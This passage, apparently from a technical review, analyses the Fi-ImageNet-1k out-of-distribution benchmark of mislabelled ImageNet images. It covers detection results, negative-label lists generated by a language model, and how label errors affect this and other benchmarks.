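| Species | 10,000 | 40.2% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 83.3% |
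| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

By FPR95, Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest set by 16.8 points. By AUROC, ImageNet-1K-OOD is slightly harder, but Bitterwolf and colleagues rejected 165 of the 400 images they sampled from it because the images showed ID objects or were unclear. On the clean sample, EVA02-L's AUROC rises to 91.3%. Fi-ImageNet-1k's lead in FPR95 also depends on the model. With a ResNet-50, it is only 7.1 points harder than the next set, SSB-hard.

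A set of 655 images is large enough for this comparison. If a detector accepts 65% of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{655}}\approx1.9\text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval is then about 61% to 69%, well above the 48.2% on ImageNet-1K-OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other sets. For every set, the average FPR95 over the samples was within 0.13 points of the full set's value.

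The set is too small to rank the best models, however. DINOv3-7B's lead of 0.6 points over EVA02-L amounts to about four images.

### Giving the models the right names

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight image-text models without further training on ImageNet. Without negative labels, the best model accepted 71.8% of the outliers. The researchers then added negative labels with NegLabel, which flags an image if it matches words for other things better than the names of normal classes.

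They tried several lists of negative labels, including a new one from GPT-5.4. For each ImageNet-1K class, they asked it for 20 equally specific things that are easy to confuse with that class in a photograph. For "German shepherd", one answer was "Dutch shepherd". They then removed any name that was already an ImageNet-1K class. The table gives FPR95. SigLIP2-g is the best of the eight models, and EOE is the earlier method that prompts a language model for likely outliers.

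| Negative labels | Number of names | Mean of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores | 0 | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| WordNet words far from the normal classes | 5,000 | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| EOE | 500 | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4's siblings | about 19,600 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Siblings and WordNet words | about 24,600 | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| True names of the outliers | 522 | 13.8% | 6.0% |

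The last row shows that these models' features distinguish most of the outliers from the normal classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is vocabulary, because nobody knows the right names in advance.

Missing names are probably the main problem, but they may not explain the whole 45-point gap between the siblings and the true names, because the list of true names is also much shorter. Each unnecessary name is another wrong match for a normal image, which lowers the image's score and pushes the threshold down. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used about 74 siblings per class instead of 20, the mean FPR95 rose to 60.9%. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 siblings would show how much of the gap comes from missing names, but they don't report that test.

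The selection of images also favours the true names, because the annotators kept an image only if they could name the object. Such images should be easier for an image-text model to match to a name.

With the true names, Fi-ImageNet-1k is no harder than ImageNet-OOD, on which the same models have a mean FPR95 of 17.0%. It is therefore hard for image-text models mostly because the outliers are difficult to anticipate. No single list anticipates them well on every dataset. On the iNaturalist plants, the WordNet words gave an FPR95 of 1.2% and the siblings 40.4%.

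### Why these outliers are hard

Fi-ImageNet-1k is difficult because it contains only pictures that people had already mislabelled. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it a strength. The benchmark selects hard images more fairly than ImageNet-O does, because the original choice of images didn't depend on any of the tested models. But the 64.4% is a failure rate on unusually confusing pictures, not an estimate of how often a detector would accept an ordinary unfamiliar object.

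The close siblings are only part of what makes the set hard. With MCM, which uses no negative labels, the image-text models accepted on average 83.1% of the siblings and 75.6% of the other outliers, compared with 60.9% on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't report separate results for the supervised classifiers, so the effect of the siblings on the 64.4% is unknown.

Some siblings are also debatable outliers. Kisel and colleagues point out that "weasel" in American English can mean the whole weasel family, which includes the tayra. So a detector that accepts a tayra as a weasel is arguably right.

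The number of outliers also depends on how annotators define the classes. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename a class rather than discard its images. For example, the 50 validation images for "canoe" all show kayaks, so all of them would be outliers under a strict reading of the name, but none would be if the class were renamed "kayak".

A more serious concern, which Rozumnyi and colleagues don't discuss, is that the training set contains outliers too. Kisel and colleagues found animals from outside ImageNet-1K, such as tayras and voles, in both the training and validation images of the weasel-family classes. If such outliers are as common in the whole training set as in the validation set, the training set contains about 17,000 of them. A classifier trained on tayras labelled "weasel" will probably accept another tayra, which is correct according to its training labels.

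Results from Volkov and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn ImageNet's labelling mistakes. Of the single-label images whose corrected label differs from the original, EVA02-L gave the corrected label for 35.6% and GPT-5.4 for 46.1%. Where the two labels agree, EVA02-L is more accurate, at 96.9% compared with 80.9% for GPT-5.4. Part of the difference may arise because the annotators could see suggestions from language models.

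Training labels can't be the main explanation, however, because the image-text models weren't trained on them and also do poorly. A ResNet-50 accepts 59.4% of NINCO's outliers and 80.2% of Fi-ImageNet-1k's, a difference of about 21 points. The difference is about 19 points for the image-text models with MCM. This comparison is crude, but it doesn't suggest that training on ImageNet-1K's labels makes Fi-ImageNet-1k much harder.

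A direct test would be to remove pictures of the 522 outlier concepts from the training set, retrain a classifier, and compare it with one trained after removing the same number of other pictures. Finding the pictures of outlier concepts would take a large search, since Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set. The automated labels that Chen, Harun and Kanan propose in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (2026) might help.

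### Wrong labels in the other benchmarks

Most tests with ImageNet-1K as the normal set count these 655 outliers as normal. For now, this has little effect on FPR95. At its usual threshold, EVA02-L rejects only about 230 of them. Leaving the ambiguous images aside, a threshold that accepts 95% of all 50,000 validation images would accept about 95.4% of the truly normal ones. A perfect detector would reject all 655 outliers, which would raise that figure to 96.3%, so the error will grow as detectors improve.

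The 655 images also lower a perfect detector's AUROC on other test sets to about 99.3%. Volkov and colleagues' estimate of 3.8% implies a drop to 98.1%.

Labels that are wrong but still within the 1,000 classes don't matter when all the classes are normal, because the image is ID either way. They matter much more in one-versus-rest and leave-one-class-out splits. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick had 20 experts check the 269 wild-animal classes in the validation set. The experts found 12.3% of the labels wrong overall and 27% wrong among reptiles. In five classes, at least 90% of the images were mislabelled.

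One of those classes is "rock crab", where only two of the 50 validation images are correct. Suppose it is the normal class, and a detector recognises rock crabs perfectly but can't tell the other 48 images from anomalies. Its AUROC would be

$$0.04\times1+0.96\times0.5=52\%$$

A detector that learned the mislabelled training images could score higher while knowing less about rock crabs.

Wrong labels also affect failure detection, in which a detector must reject the classifier's mistakes. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining ImageNet predictions counted as mistakes for a few top models and found that nearly half were correct. A test that uses the original labels penalises a detector for accepting those correct answers.

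Mislabelled training images can weaken detectors. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained 396 classifiers on clean or noisy labels and ran 20 post-hoc detectors on each. With human errors in about 9% of CIFAR-10's training labels, ViM's AUROC fell from 95.7% to 89.9%. They studied only CIFAR and a clothing dataset, and only mislabelled images that belonged to another class in the same dataset, so the effect of training on true outliers such as the tayras is still unmeasured.
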